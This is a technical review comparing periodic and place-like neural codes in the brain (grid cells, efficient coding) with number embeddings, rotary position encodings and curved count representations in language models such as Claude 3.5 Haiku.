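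A counting argument shows how much range is left. Suppose that a decoder can tell two phases apart only if they differ by at least a fraction δ of a period. Each module then has 1/δ distinguishable phases, and *N* modules have (1/δ)^*N* combinations. Each combination accounts for a stretch of about δλ, so the range is at most about

*D* ≈ λ(1/δ)^(*N*−1)

Every additional module multiplies this limit by 1/δ. Fiete and colleagues then searched numerically for the first position that a decoder would confuse with the start. The range grew exponentially with the number of modules, but the exponent was about 0.62 times the one in the formula. Twelve modules with periods from 30 to 74 centimetres and δ = 1/5 covered 2 kilometres at a resolution of 6 centimetres, and 24 modules covered 200,000 kilometres.

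They estimate that the 12 modules would need about 50,000 neurons, while place cells would need about 10 billion to cover a square with 2-kilometre sides. The comparison is somewhat biased against place cells because it allots ten neurons to every 6-centimetre square, whereas broad, overlapping fields can locate an animal much more finely than their own spacing. But even if overlap reduced the number a thousandfold, it would still be ten times the million or so neurons in a rat's hippocampus.

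Vágó and Ujfalussy (2018), in *Robust and efficient coding with grid cells*, found that the periods need precise tuning when there are only two modules. If the periods are in the ratio 3 to 2, both phases return to zero after three of the shorter periods, so the code repeats. The best ratio is the golden ratio, about 1.618, but ratios very close to it can be among the worst. With more modules, the range depends much less on the exact periods, and for realistic numbers of modules, random periods come close to the optimum.

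### Precision and the best ratio between periods

Periodic codes can also use their capacity to represent a fixed range more precisely. In a design by Mathis, Herz and Stemmler (2012), in *Resolution of Nested Neuronal Representations Can Be Exponential in the Number*, the first module is an ordinary place code for the whole range, and each later module has a shorter period than the one before. Halving a module's period makes its tuning curves twice as steep and so quadruples its Fisher information. However, the module repeats more often, and the earlier modules must be accurate enough to identify the right repeat. Mathis and colleagues therefore set each period in proportion to the error of the previous module:

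λₖ₊₁ = *C*λₖ / √*J*

Here *J* is the Fisher information of a module whose period equals the whole range, so the typical error of module *k* is λₖ/√*J*. *C* is a safety factor of at least 1. The finest of *L* modules contributes information of *J*^*L* / *C*^(2(*L*−1)), which grows exponentially with *L*. Adding the same neurons to the place code instead would increase its information only in proportion to their number.

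Mathis and colleagues simulated modules of 83 noisy neurons and found that the benefit of adding modules depended on the safety factor *C*. With *C* = 20 each added module reduced the error as predicted, but with *C* = 1 extra modules brought no improvement, even though the error predicted from the Fisher information was still lower. Fisher information concerns only small changes in a value, so it doesn't account for the chance that the decoder picks the wrong repeat. A high *d*′ between neighbouring values therefore doesn't rule out confusion between distant ones, which must be checked separately for any periodic code, in a brain or in a transformer.

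In the supporting information to their paper on grid cells, Sreenivasan and Fiete (2011) compared a grid code with a single-peaked code that used the same number of neurons. If both have the same tuning width relative to their periods, the grid code has (*R*/λ)² times the Fisher information, where *R* is the range and λ is the grid period. A real decoder doesn't gain all of this, because some of the modules' information is used to rule out distant positions. They also treated the brightness of each pixel in an image as a location, then added noise and decoded it 20 times in succession. The grid code removed nearly all the noise in each round and kept the images close to the originals, while the single-peaked code left them badly degraded.

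Wei, Prentice and Balasubramanian (2015), in *A principle of economy predicts the functional architecture of grid cells*, calculate which periods let nested modules use the fewest neurons. In their example, an animal's position on an 8-metre track must be known to within 1 metre. This takes eight place cells with fields 1 metre wide, or six grid cells in pairs with periods of 8, 4 and 2 metres. More generally, if adjacent periods differ by a factor of *r*, each module needs a number of cells proportional to *r*, and the number of modules is proportional to 1/ln *r*. The total is therefore proportional to *r*/ln *r*, which is smallest when *r* = *e*, or about 2.72. On a two-dimensional floor, each module needs a number of cells proportional to *r*², and the best ratio falls to √*e*, about 1.65. If the decoder pools the activity of all the cells instead of using the most active one in each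 module, the best ratios are about 2.3 on a track and 1.44 on a floor.

Experimenters have measured average ratios of 1.64 in one set of rats and 1.42 in a larger set. These agree well with the theory, but this is not a very demanding test, because with the pooling decoder any ratio from 1.28 to 1.66 requires at most 5 percent more neurons than the best one. With the simpler decoder, the same is true from 1.43 to 1.96. The measured ratios are also consistent with the view that the modules jointly cover distances much longer than any one period, since Vágó and Ujfalussy found that this design works with almost any set of periods.

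### Updating a position and comparing two positions

Regular spacing also makes the code simpler to update. When a rat moves forward, adding the distance it moved to every module's phase gives the new phases. Fiete and colleagues point out that no module needs information from another, unlike in decimal addition, where 9 + 1 requires a carry into the next column. Cells with several irregularly placed fields could also give each location its own combination of active cells, but a network would need a separate rule for updating each combination.

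Comparing two positions is harder. With periods of 17, 18 and 19, positions 16 and 5,813 have almost the same phases, (16, 16, 16) and (16, 17, 18), although they are nearly the full range apart. Fiete and colleagues conclude that a simple linear readout of grid cells cannot compute long distances.

A linear probe should fail on a purely periodic code whose range is many times its longest period. A linear probe recovers Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count very well, so the model cannot be using such a code to represent the count. Its ten counting features also suggest a localized code.

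### Periods in number embeddings

The strongest candidates for a grid-like code in language models are number embeddings, the vectors that represent number tokens at the start of the residual stream. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou et al., 2026) applied a Fourier transform to the embeddings of the numbers from 0 to 999 to measure how strongly they vary at each period. Every pretrained language model it compared had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10. The same peaks already appear in how often each number occurs in text.

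Periods 2, 5 and 10 have hardly any combinatorial range. Their least common multiple is 10, so together they determine only a number's last digit. All numbers below 1,000 that end in 7, such as 17, 417 and 997, have identical phases. Periods 2 and 5 add no range to period 10, but they make the last digits easier to tell apart. For example, the wave with period 2 gives opposite values to 6 and 7, which are neighbours on the wave with period 10. Periods of 7, 11 and 13 would distinguish 1,001 numbers, but those periods don't stand out. *Computing with Residue Numbers in High-Dimensional Representation* applies combinatorial residue codes to vectors, so using vectors does not rule out such codes.

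Longer periods, such as 100 and 1,000, could extend the range, much as adding digits does. A component that grows with the number's magnitude could also extend it. If this component places a number within 4 of 415 and the phases give a last digit of 7, the number must be 417. This would be a nested code like the one Mathis and colleagues studied, with a coarse component that doesn't repeat and a fine one that does. Some researchers have proposed that a model represents numbers as a helix, which combines linear and periodic components in this way.

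A Fourier peak at period 10 doesn't by itself show that a linear probe can recover a number's last digit. Fu and colleagues trained a transformer and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on the same text. The LSTM's embeddings had the stronger period-10 component, but linear probes could recover the last digit only from the transformer's embeddings. In the LSTM, the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit varied so much that this variation obscured the periodic signal.

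### Sinusoidal and rotary position encodings

For token positions, transformers have periodic codes by design. The attention calculation itself contains no direct information about where tokens are, so engineers add it. In the original transformer of 2017, they added a fixed vector to each token's embedding, made up of pairs sin(θₘ*s*) and cos(θₘ*s*) for position *s*, with a different frequency θₘ for each pair. Most current language models use rotary position encoding, or RoPE, which acts inside the attention heads instead. RoPE splits the two vectors in a head's score, the query *W*Q *x*ᵢ and the key *W*K *x*ⱼ, into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair (*u*₁, *u*₂) at position *s* to

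(*u*₁ cos θₘ*s* − *u*₂ sin θₘ*s*, *u*₁ sin θₘ*s* + *u*₂ cos θₘ*s*)

Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, give the standard frequencies as

θₘ = *b*^(−2*m*/*d*), for *m* = 0, 1, …, *d*/2 − 1

where *d* is the number of coordinates in the query and *b*, the base, is typically 10,000. Each pair completes a rotation every 2π/θₘ tokens.

The angle of a pair corresponds to the phase of a grid module. Updating is equally simple, because moving one token along adds a fixed angle to each pair. If both tokens move by the same amount, their queries and keys rotate together and the score stays the same. The contribution of one pair therefore depends on position only through the distance *r* between the tokens. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie (2026), in *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage*, write it as

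*A* cos(θₘ*r*) + *B* sin(θₘ*r*)

where *A* and *B* depend on the contents of the query and key.

With 64 frequencies and a base of 10,000, the periods run from about 6 tokens to about 54,000, and adjacent periods differ by a factor of 10,000^(1/64), or about 1.155. This spacing is much closer than in grid modules, where the factor is roughly 1.4. Because text is one-dimensional, the better comparison may be with the one-dimensional optimum of Wei and colleagues, a factor of *e*, which would cover the same range with about ten periods. But there is little reason to expect RoPE to have the same ratio, because their theory minimises the number of noisy neurons, whereas RoPE's pairs have no spike noise and also carry the content that a head compares.

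A bigger difference is that a head receives the sum of the pairs' contributions, not a list of phases. If training sets *A* and *B* so that every pair's contribution peaks at the same distance, the sum peaks there too, giving the head a localized receptive field over distance. Suppose a head should attend to the previous token, at distance 1. The fastest pair rotates by 1 radian per token. By itself, it gives distance 7 a score of 96 percent of the peak but distance 2 only 54 percent, because distance 7 is almost one full period past distance 1. Adding the next pair at equal strength lowers the score at distance 7 to 71 percent, and further pairs can lower it more. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) gives a construction that puts the highest attention weight at any chosen distance, and reports that heads in Google's Gemma 7B use high frequencies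 in a closely similar way.

### Which frequencies trained models use

Trained models use RoPE's frequencies unevenly. Wu and colleagues measured how strongly each frequency contributes to the attention scores in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The contributions were nearly uniform before training and concentrated at low frequencies afterwards. The pattern was similar for general instructions and mathematics problems.

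*Round and Round We Go!* attributes the low frequencies to semantic attention, in which a head matches content wherever it occurs. Wu and colleagues object that a slow rotation still changes the score with distance, only more gradually. In their theory, a cosine at frequency θ ranks distances unambiguously for half a period, or π/θ tokens. If the relevant distances extend to *W* tokens, the highest frequency that ranks them all unambiguously is π/*W*, which also separates them best on average. They tested this by training small transformers on artificial sequences in which a hidden value stayed constant over blocks of 32 to 2,048 tokens. The models' average frequency was about 3.02 divided by the block length, close to the predicted π.

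Studies of language models point to a similar scale. Karypis and colleagues made the frequencies learnable and trained models of up to 2.5 billion parameters. One pair came to dominate the positional part of the scores, with a period about 2.2 times the training length, so half a period just covers the whole context. In models with fixed frequencies, *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026) identifies a "Global Positional Band" with periods of 2,650 to 3,533 tokens for a training length of 2,048. Raising the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000 moved the band to different pairs, but its periods were still 2,650 to 4,080 tokens. Half a period covers the full 2,048 tokens only if the period is at least 4,096, and most of these fall well short of that, so the half-period rule is only approximate.

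These periods suggest that models do not rely on the combinatorial range of a grid code. The main long-range signal comes from periods longer than the training context, which are nearly unambiguous on their own, while faster pairs add local precision, an arrangement closer to a nested code. Fitting the code to the training length also hurts retrieval from longer texts. In *Two Principles for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, models pretrained without the band were markedly better at retrieving a single fact from texts longer than those in training.

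Heavy use of a low frequency isn't always a sign of position coding. *Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models* (2025) links unusually large values at low frequencies to attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention from many positions. Fixed frequencies may also be a poor fit for some heads. In a small retrieval experiment, *AdaRoPE* (2026) found that a head that could learn its frequencies used many more of its pairs than a head with fixed frequencies, which used only a few.

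Engineers sometimes stretch the code after training by dividing every frequency by the same number. Dividing by 4 gives a distance of 400 tokens the code that 100 tokens had before, so each pair covers four times the range at a quarter of the resolution. Grid cells can also rescale temporarily when experimenters resize a familiar enclosure. Wu and colleagues argue that stretching helps a language model when the relevant distances grow with the text, as they roughly do in natural language, and can fail when those distances stay fixed.

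Engineers chose the sines and cosines, so periodic attention scores are not evidence that training discovers grid-like codes. Training determines only how strongly a head uses each frequency. When Karypis and colleagues let training change the frequencies too, the fast ones stayed close to their standard values, but the slow ones moved towards zero, which nearly switches off their rotation. The benefit was small, as standard RoPE needed only 3.4 percent more computation to match the largest model. The rotation was still built in, so the experiment can't show whether a model would develop a periodic code by itself.

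RoPE also measures distance in tokens, not characters, so the code that a model uses for a character count is learned rather than designed.

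## Theory: why representations of ordered quantities curve, ripple and compress

Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the character count, a single number, as a curve that bends through six dimensions. Some theories of why such curves arise start from the limited capacity of a model's activations, and others start from the statistics of its training text. These theories make different predictions about the same curves.

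### Between one dimension and one per value

Suppose a model must represent the counts from 1 to 150 with vectors no longer than 1. A straight line can then run at most from −1 to 1, so neighbouring counts are only 0.013 apart and a little noise makes them indistinguishable. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a longer line would require enormous vectors for some counts. It would also help little, because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each layer processes it. This preserves only the vectors' directions, which span at most 180 degrees along a line.

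The model could instead give each count its own axis. Any two counts would then be 1.41 apart, over 100 times the spacing on the line. But 150 dimensions is a lot for one quantity when the residual stream must carry thousands of other features. And because all counts would be equally far apart, noise could turn 42 into 97 as easily as into 43.

A curve that bends through a few dimensions can be longer than a straight line in the same space, so it can place neighbouring counts further apart while still keeping nearby counts more similar than distant ones.

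Bending also lets later layers compute more functions of a quantity as weighted sums of its coordinates. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, consider which functions a layer can obtain this way. An arc in two dimensions is enough to read off the quantity itself. Their construction uses a curve in *p* + 2 dimensions to make every polynomial up to order *p* available. A neuron that is active only for counts between 40 and 60, like a place cell on a track, needs a weighted sum that rises and then falls, which is impossible if the representation is a straight line.

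### Where ringing comes from

In ringing, the similarity between two values' representations falls below zero as the values move apart, then becomes positive again. Gurnee and colleagues derive ringing from an ideal pattern of similarity that needs more dimensions than are available.

Place *n* values around a circle, where the algebra is exact, and let *f*(*m*) be the ideal cosine similarity between values *m* steps apart. It is 1 at *m* = 0, positive for a few neighbours on each side and zero beyond them. The matrix of all the similarities is circulant, meaning that each row is the previous row shifted by one place. If *n* is odd, *f* breaks down into waves:

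*f*(*m*) = (1/*n*) [λ₀ + 2λ₁ cos(2π*m*/*n*) + 2λ₂ cos(4π*m*/*n*) + …]

where λₖ = Σ *f*(*m*) cos(2π*km*/*n*), summed over one full turn. The constant takes one dimension and each frequency takes two, one for a cosine coordinate and one for a sine. Reproducing *f* exactly can therefore take all *n* dimensions. With fewer, the best approximation in squared error keeps the terms with the largest coefficients, which for a bump like *f* are mostly the low frequencies. The high frequencies had been cancelling the low ones away from the peak. Without them, the low-frequency waves show.

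In the simplest example, a constant and two frequencies with equal weights survive. The vector for the value at angle θ is

*v*(θ) = (1, √2 cos θ, √2 sin θ, √2 cos 2θ, √2 sin 2θ) / √5

which has length 1, and the similarity of two values separated by θ is

(1 + 2 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ) / 5

The table compares this with a version whose weights decrease as frequency rises, (3 + 4 cos θ + 2 cos 2θ)/9.

| Separation | Similarity, equal weights | Similarity, tapered weights |
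|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 36° | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 72° | 0 | 0.29 |
| 104° | −0.25 | 0.03 |
| 144° | 0 | 0.04 |
| 180° | 0.20 | 0.11 |

The tapered similarity is never negative, so a curve in five dimensions need not have negative similarities. But its peak is wider and its curve is shorter, with a length of 7.3 compared with 8.9, so neighbouring values are closer together. Strong ringing comes from packing the most resolution into few dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues call rippled representations optimal in the sense that they are closest in squared error to the ideal similarity. A smoother curve could be better under a different measure of error.

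The sign of ringing is a rebound in similarity at larger distances. Negative similarity alone is not enough, because researchers often subtract the average vector before comparing representations, which makes some similarities negative even on a plain circle, where the similarity is cos θ.

A later layer can remove the rebound with a threshold. Suppose a neuron has input weights *v*(θ₀) and subtracts 0.25 before applying a ReLU. It is then active only within about 57 degrees of θ₀. Neurons can thus have single, place-like receptive fields even when every coordinate of their input is periodic. No position is ambiguous, because the slowest wave completes only one cycle over the whole range.

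The theory also implies that a sharper peak in the same number of dimensions should ring more, with higher secondary peaks. In Haiku, Gurnee and colleagues found that the similarity peaks narrow and the secondary peaks rise over the first four layers, as expected.

### Sliding a curve along itself

A single matrix can move every point on the example's curve by the same angle α. It leaves the constant alone, rotates the first pair of coordinates by α and rotates the second pair by 2α. A model could use this matrix to compare two quantities, such as a character count and a line width. It would shift one along the curve by a fixed distance and take its dot product with the other, which is largest when the two differ by that distance. If each quantity were represented in one dimension, a linear map could only rescale it, and the product of the count and the width would grow with both instead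 of peaking when the line is nearly full.

For most curves, no single linear map moves every point to its neighbour. A linear map in six dimensions is determined by where it sends six linearly independent points. If it sends six of 150 points to their neighbours, nothing guarantees that it will do the same for the other 144. It will if the similarity of any two points depends only on their separation, because sliding all the points along the curve then preserves every length and angle and is therefore a rotation. An irregular curve bends more in some places than in others, so no rotation can slide it along itself.

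For a quantity with two ends, sliding pushes the last few values off the end of the curve, so the property can hold only in the interior. It is also inexact if the values crowd together at one end, because a fixed rotation then covers more characters in some places than in others. Haiku's counts crowd together as they grow, but the character-count curve is still close to the ideal. Gurnee and colleagues found that Fourier components explained up to 10 percent less of its variance than the same number of principal components, which explain the most variance possible.

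### A simulation of crowded points

Gurnee and colleagues also produced ripples without any Fourier analysis. They simulated 100 points on a sphere in six-dimensional space and gave them a fixed circular order. Each point attracted the six nearest points on either side of it in the order and repelled all the others. After every step, the program moved the points back onto the sphere and slightly reduced their speed. The points settled into a rippling curve, and the matrix of their similarities had two rings on either side of the diagonal. Narrowing the zone of attraction or adding dimensions made the curve bend and ripple more. In three dimensions, the curve looked like the seam of a baseball. Modell and colleagues had found similar shapes in language models' representations of colours, dates and years.

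Ripples appear in this simulation even though its points have no text to predict. They arise whenever many ordered values are crowded into a few dimensions and only close neighbours should be similar, so they are weak evidence about what a representation is for. Crowding doesn't fully explain Haiku's curve, however. A linear map can approximately slide Haiku's curve along itself, which is generally impossible for the simulated curves. Something else must make Haiku's curve more regular, possibly because the model needs to compare positions or because the training text is itself regular.

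### Path length as distance between concepts

Modell and colleagues ask what distances along such a curve mean. They define a feature as a set of possible values with a distance between them, such as the years of a century and the number of years separating any two. They then make two assumptions. The first is that values correspond one-to-one with directions in activation space, and that the correspondence is continuous. The second concerns only nearby values *z* and *z*′, whose cosine similarity should depend on the distance *d* between them:

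cos(*v*(*z*), *v*(*z*′)) = *g*(*d*²), with *g*′(0) < 0

For vectors of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2*g*(*d*²). Since *g*(0) = 1, this is approximately −2*g*′(0)*d*² when *d* is small. Adding up many small steps gives their theorem:

length along the curve = √(−2*g*′(0)) × distance between the values

In the five-dimensional example, the similarity is about 1 − θ² for small θ, so the curve advances by √2 per radian, which agrees with its total length of 8.9. Straight-line distance is not proportional to θ. Because of ringing, the points for values 180 degrees apart are closer together than those for values 104 degrees apart.

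Unlike the theories of crowding, this theory predicts that path length is proportional to some natural distance between values. Modell and colleagues tested this on the years 1900 to 1999 in GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019, after using a sparse autoencoder to isolate the representation of years. The years lay along the curve in almost perfect order. Path length was nearly proportional to differences in log(2019 − year), with a correlation of 0.99, rather than to the number of years between them. On this scale the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. For dates in a separate text-embedding model, path length fitted ordinary distance around the calendar, with a correlation of 0.97.

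The correlation for years is weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers chose the logarithmic scale after the ordinary one had failed. The theory doesn't determine which distance a model will use, so a researcher who tries enough scales may find one that fits. It also doesn't determine the curve's overall shape, since curves of the same length can ripple a lot or a little. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along the activation curves for weekdays and months in Llama 3.1 8B approximately match distances between the model's output probabilities. Those output distances don't depend on the researcher's idea of the concept.

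### Circles and ripples from word co-occurrence

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the shape from text. They begin with word embedding models such as word2vec, which learn one vector per word from how often pairs of words appear near each other. If *P*ᵢⱼ is the probability that words *i* and *j* co-occur, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are their individual probabilities, these models approximately learn the largest components of the matrix

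*M*ᵢⱼ = (*P*ᵢⱼ − *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ) / [½(*P*ᵢⱼ + *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ)]

An entry is positive when two words appear together more often than expected by chance. For the twelve months, the entries depend almost entirely on how many months apart the words are. For example, March and April co-occur about as much, relative to chance, as September and October. This property, called translation symmetry, makes the months' part of the matrix circulant. The mathematics is the same as in the derivation of ringing, except that the similarities come from word counts rather than an ideal pattern.

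This theory can predict a curve's proportions before anyone examines the model. In both Wikipedia's months and its years, co-occurrence falls off roughly exponentially with separation. If σ is the distance over which it falls by a factor of *e*, on a scale where the whole range has length 2, the wave with frequency *k* has amplitude

*a* = √(2σ / (1 + σ²*k*²))

Higher frequencies therefore have smaller amplitudes, which is why plots of the two largest components show a simple circle or arc and ripples appear only in the third. The decline is gradual; for months, the formula implies that the second frequency has at least half the amplitude of the first for any σ.

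For a range with ends, such as historical years, the theory predicts waves that don't complete a whole number of cycles over the range. With σ = 1, the slowest wave completes about 0.65 of a cycle and the next about 1.05. Plotting any two components against each other should give a Lissajous curve, the figure traced by a point that oscillates at one frequency horizontally and another vertically. Karkada and colleagues found such curves in embeddings trained on Wikipedia, and the predicted shapes also matched representations in large language models well.

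Linear probes work on curved representations because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each extra wave improves the fit. For a one-dimensional quantity, the theory predicts that the squared error falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of waves. This may be one reason a linear probe reads Haiku's character count so accurately.

Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrences between months from a Wikipedia matrix covering 25,000 words, then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order (they left out May, which is also a verb). This happened because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more often near "December" and "beach" more often near "August", so the rest of the vocabulary contains enough information to reconstruct the circle. Number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season,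 did not restore it.

However, the derivation applies to words with fixed vectors, and no word means "42 characters into the line". The model has to compute that quantity from context, so word co-occurrences can't directly explain Haiku's character-count curve. Theories based on capacity also predict that a quantity with a smaller range needs fewer dimensions, which co-occurrence does not predict. Haiku's representation of the number of characters remaining in a line, which matters only near the end of the line, lies mostly in two dimensions.

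Years fit translation symmetry less well. If co-occurrence depended only on the interval between two years, equal intervals should have equal lengths along the curve, apart from effects at the ends. But GPT-2 small spaces recent years farther apart. Some other property of the data must break the symmetry, and an obvious candidate is that people write about recent years more often.

### Why the scale may be logarithmic

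Efficient coding is the hypothesis that sensory systems convey as much information as they can with limited resources, which implies that they should devote more resources to common values. In 1981 Simon Laughlin tested this on neurons in the blowfly's visual system. A neuron with a limited range of responses and no noise conveys the most information when it uses every response level equally often. Its response to a value *s* should then be proportional to the fraction of values below *s*. Laughlin measured contrasts in natural scenes and found that the neurons' response curve closely resembled the cumulative distribution of those contrasts.

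The logarithm follows if the probability of a value is proportional to 1/*s* between a smallest value *a* and a largest value *b*. The fraction of values below *s* is then

*F*(*s*) = ln(*s*/*a*) / ln(*b*/*a*)

Doubling *s* always adds the same amount to the response. The slope of the response is proportional to 1/*s*, so the smallest change in *s* that noticeably changes the response is proportional to *s*, which is Weber's law.

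Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014), in *Efficient Sensory Encoding and Bayesian Inference with Heterogeneous Neural Populations*, extended the argument to populations with peaked tuning curves. They let the density of units *d*(*s*) and their peak firing rate *g*(*s*) vary over the range, and required the tuning curves to overlap by the same proportion everywhere. Doubling the density then halves both the spacing and the width, so Fisher information is proportional to *d*²*g*. With *N* units, an average of *R* spikes and a probability *p*(*s*) for each value, the problem is to maximise

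∫ *p*(*s*) log[*d*(*s*)² *g*(*s*)] d*s*

subject to ∫ *d*(*s*) d*s* = *N* and ∫ *p*(*s*)*g*(*s*) d*s* = *R*. At the maximum, 2*p*(*s*)/*d*(*s*) must be the same everywhere, which gives

*d*(*s*) = *Np*(*s*) and *g*(*s*) = *R*

Each unit covers an equal share of the probability. *A Dynamic Efficient Sensory Encoding Approach to Adaptive Tuning in Neural Models* uses this rule to place speed-tuned units in a model of vision, with densely spaced, narrowly tuned units for common speeds and sparsely spaced, broadly tuned units for rare ones. Both the width of a tuning curve and the smallest noticeable difference are inversely proportional to *p*(*s*). If *p*(*s*) is proportional to 1/*s*, both grow in proportion to *s*.

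This may explain why receptive fields for number widen with magnitude in animals, and why Haiku's counting features widen at higher counts. But Haiku's widen much less than a 1/*s* distribution would require. Ten units covering 1 to 150 would each have to span a factor of about 1.65, so the first would end below 2 and the last would run from 91 to 150. Haiku has, for example, a feature for 35 to 55 characters and another for about 45 to 65. If the second spanned the same ratio as the first, it would extend to about 71.

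There is little reason to expect character counts to follow a 1/*s* distribution. A line of 80 characters passes through every lower count, so the frequency of a count depends on how many lines are at least that long, and it stays nearly level until lines start to end. Counting errors could also widen the fields, even if every count were equally common. If the model's estimate of each token's length is slightly off, and these errors are independent, the error in the total grows with the square root of the number of tokens.

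Written numbers come closer to the assumption. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, counted about six million integers between 1 and 1,000 in web text and found that their frequency falls roughly as 1/*s*^0.77. An efficient code for this distribution would be a strongly compressive power law, similar to a logarithm. The smallest noticeable difference would be about 35 times as large at 1,000 as at 10, compared with 100 times under Weber's law. Direct tests for logarithmic spacing in language models have given mixed results.

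The prediction depends even more on what the code optimises. Ganguli and Simoncelli also solved the problem for a code that minimises the average squared discrimination threshold instead of maximising information. The threshold is then proportional to *p*(*s*)^(−1/4), so with the frequencies of written numbers it would be only about 2.4 times as large at 1,000 as at 10. Logarithmic spacing therefore requires both a suitable distribution and an objective close to maximising information, and it isn't obvious that next-token prediction is such an objective.

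Even Laughlin's blowfly data may not support the idea that the neural code maximises information. Park and Pillow (2026) reanalysed the data in *Bayesian efficient coding* and found that a code minimising the average square root of the decoding error fitted the measured responses better. Its typical deviation from the data was 0.015, on a scale where the full response is 1, compared with 0.051 for the information-maximising code. The two codes predict similar curves, so the classic match with the cumulative distribution does not easily distinguish them.

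Trained networks don't always place their tuning curves where the formula puts them. *Population codes of prior knowledge learned through environmental regularities* describes a network whose tuning curves peaked most often on either side of the most common value, possibly because this puts the steep, most informative parts of the curves where the values are common. Counting peaks is therefore an unreliable test of efficient coding in a transformer. Measuring how well the activations separate neighbouring values tests the prediction about precision more directly.

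### Shared statistics or a shared strategy

If a language model and a brain both represent a quantity on a compressed or circular scale, they might have arrived at the same strategy, or they might have learned from similarly structured data. In the case of months and years, the word embedding results favour the second explanation, because an embedding model produces the same circles even though it has no layers, no neurons with thresholds and no need to locate anything. Finding such a circle in a transformer is therefore little evidence that the transformer works like a brain.

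Cacioli treats transformers as a natural experiment on this question. They learn from numbers with roughly the right distribution but have no metabolic constraints or limits on firing rates, so logarithmic geometry in them would suggest that the data are enough to produce it. But the experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data, because transformers also have a fixed number of dimensions, and features in superposition compete for them. Compression could therefore still be a response to limited resources in both brains and transformers, although the limited resources are different.

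Karkada and colleagues note that a grid cell's firing pattern resembles the sum of a few waves, and suggest that any network, shallow or deep, would produce such waves if it learned to predict an animal's next position from its past movements. If so, the same mathematics would apply to the entorhinal cortex and to word embeddings, since in both cases the relation between two items depends mainly on the distance between them. Neuroscience would then be a good guide to which shapes to look for in a transformer, but not to how the transformer computes them. Showing that brains and transformers share a strategy would require evidence about the computation itself, such as separate components that each respond over part of a range and whose outputs the model combines.

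## Training experiments: what makes place-like, grid-like and periodic codes appear

It is hard to tell from a trained network whether its code came from the task, the data or the architecture. Researchers can separate these causes by training their own networks and changing one factor at a time. Much of this work uses recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry a state vector from each step to the next.

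### Grid-like units in networks that track position

Path integration means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. In 2018 Christopher Cueva and Xue-Xin Wei trained recurrent networks to work out a simulated animal's coordinates from its velocity. They added noise and a penalty on activity, and some units became active at regularly spaced locations, though often on a square lattice instead of a triangular one. The same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind reported grid-like units in a larger network. Ben Sorscher and colleagues later argued that Banino's patterns were indistinguishable from smoothed noise, and obtained clearer triangular grids by preventing negative activity and changing what the network had to output. These results suggested that grid cells are a natural solution to path integration.

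### The dispute over readout targets

A readout target is the pattern that a network's output units are trained to produce at each location. It can be a pair of coordinates or the activity of simulated place cells, each with a Gaussian bump as its tuning curve. Sorscher and colleagues surrounded each bump with a dip by subtracting a wide bump from a narrow one.

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained over 11,000 networks with different architectures, nonlinearities and targets. Most learned to locate a simulated animal to within 10 centimetres in a box 2.2 metres wide. Few contained even one unit that passed a lenient test for grid-like firing, although the search concentrated on settings that had produced grids before. Networks trained to output coordinates or plain Gaussian bumps had no such units.

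The surrounding dip and its exact form were both essential. The earlier papers described a difference of two Gaussians, but their code used a variant called a difference of softmaxes. When Schaeffer and his co-authors densely searched ordinary differences of Gaussians, only one of 1,086 runs scored higher than the networks with softmax targets, and two other runs with the same settings but different random seeds did not.

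Fourier analysis explains why the dip matters. A Gaussian bump consists mostly of low frequencies, and subtracting a wider bump of equal volume removes the lowest of them. If the widths are σ and 2σ on a two-dimensional floor, the strength of the target at frequency *k* is proportional to

exp(−σ²*k*²/2) − exp(−2σ²*k*²)

This is largest at *k* ≈ 0.96/σ, which means waves with a period of about 6.5σ. Three such waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a triangular grid. Doubling σ doubles the period, so the target's width sets the grid's spacing. In Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, the spacing did increase with the target's width. Almost all their networks developed just one module, whereas rats have several.

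Sorscher and colleagues replied that their theory had already predicted which targets would produce grids, and that grids appeared as predicted. In the simulations, grids appeared only within the predicted range of targets, but most networks in that range had none. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, maintained that grid-like tuning almost never appears unless researchers insert it by means unrelated to path integration.

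A brain could simply have the right parameters, so sensitivity to them is not decisive. A more serious problem is that real place cells don't have the required dip around their firing fields. In the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022), Fiete calls the requirements on the readout "very specific, not physiological".

By 2026 the dispute had narrowed. Several groups, including Schaeffer's, had obtained grid cells without simulated place cells by training networks to path integrate and keep different positions distinguishable, with limited, non-negative activity. Without path integration, the grids in a module of such a model tend not to share an orientation. But path integration is not sufficient to produce grid cells, and with enough neurons a place code is the best solution even when the network path integrates. The mechanism also remains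 unresolved. In some standard recurrent networks with grid-like units, other units with striped firing patterns do the path integration, and the network can still path integrate without the grid-like ones.

Networks with other readouts develop other kinds of cell. Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues, in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map*, trained a recurrent network whose position estimate was the average of its output units' preferred locations, weighted by each unit's activity. The output units became place-like, and most of the recurrent units feeding them became tuned to boundaries, as the older models of place cells had proposed. The network learned to path integrate, but no grid-like units appeared.

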